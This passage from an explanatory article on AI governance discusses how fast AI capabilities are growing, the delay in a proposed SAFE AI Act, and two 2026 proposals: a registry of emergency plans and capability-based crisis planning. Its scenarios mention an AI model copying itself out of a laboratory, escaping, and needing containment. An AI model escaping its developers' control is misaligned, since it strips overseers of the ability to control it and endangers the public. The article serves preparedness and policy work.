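An adaptive strategy needs warnings that come early enough to act on. The Thames planners have decades, but governments may have only months with AI.

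Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, becoming 32 times as long. The table shows the effect of this growth.

| When the law passes | Time horizon then | Time horizon when most rules take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 22 working weeks |
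| When AI reaches two-week projects | 80 hours | 64 working weeks |

For the rules to apply by the time AI could handle two-week projects, Congress would have had to pass them when the time horizon was about two and a half hours. According to METR's figures, models reached the two-and-a-half-hour mark in 2025.

Trends like this can slow down. Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests of AI exaggerate its practical effects, and they expect slow adoption, which would give governments much longer to deal with job losses or bad medical software. But slow adoption would help less with a danger that begins inside a laboratory, where the developers can use a new model the day they finish it.

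The RAND researchers warn against treating their signs as automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered difficult tests without much change in policy, and people will dispute what any new result means. Their caution is sensible, since a badly chosen tripwire could trigger an expensive and unnecessary response. But spending a year arguing is also harmful when the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year.

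So waiting for a sign is reasonable only for actions that a government can take quickly. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, and could hold that power in reserve for years. Training evaluators, tracking down chips and negotiating with China take far longer, so governments have to begin them before the evidence is clear. They can do so without deciding whether they will ever order a halt.

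### Two proposals for planning ahead

Two papers from 2026 suggest how governments could prepare without first agreeing on a forecast. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of plans for possible AI emergencies. An independent panel would write the scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers, power companies and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to switch off the same computers.

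This addresses the problem with tripwires, because people would argue about the response before the emergency. It also suits people who disagree about probabilities. An optimist who thinks a model will never escape can still say what a cloud provider should do if one does, and may accept a stricter plan because he doesn't expect anyone to need it.

Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, and suggests that they post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act. The bond would have to be large. If pausing a model for a month meant losing $1 billion in sales, a company would save money by breaking its promise and forfeiting a $100 million bond. Organisations could also mistake having a plan for being prepared, so the proposal includes regular exercises.

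*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, also led by Mengesha, applies the armed forces' method to AI. It starts with 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, raters judge whether a government would need a given ability, how well it would work and what harm it might do. The abilities include containing a model already in use and mobilising several agencies at once.

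In a small trial, most ways of setting priorities ranked the abilities governments could prepare in nearly the same order, with mobilising agencies and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that holds in a full study, governments could begin these preparations without agreeing on how cautious to be. Counting only abilities that could decisively end a crisis changed the ranking. Mobilising agencies then qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use qualified in 32%. Coordination is useful in many emergencies, but a government that can only coordinate may be unable to end one.

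The trial also suggests that partial preparation can be worth very little. The researchers rated 13 abilities and judged that governments couldn't improvise 12 of them during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, and none of those 12 had a substitute. A government that could detect an escaped model and find the computers running it, but had no legal power to shut them down, would have spent most of the money and still failed.

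There is little evidence for either proposal. No government has tested the registry, and the trial covered only 13 of 65 abilities, with no more than two ratings of each. The planning method can't be used to decide when a government should act, so it would need something like the registry as well. A full study would take thousands of expert judgements, but it would cost little compared with most of the measures it would help to choose between. The experts would have to work quickly, because time horizons are doubling every few months.
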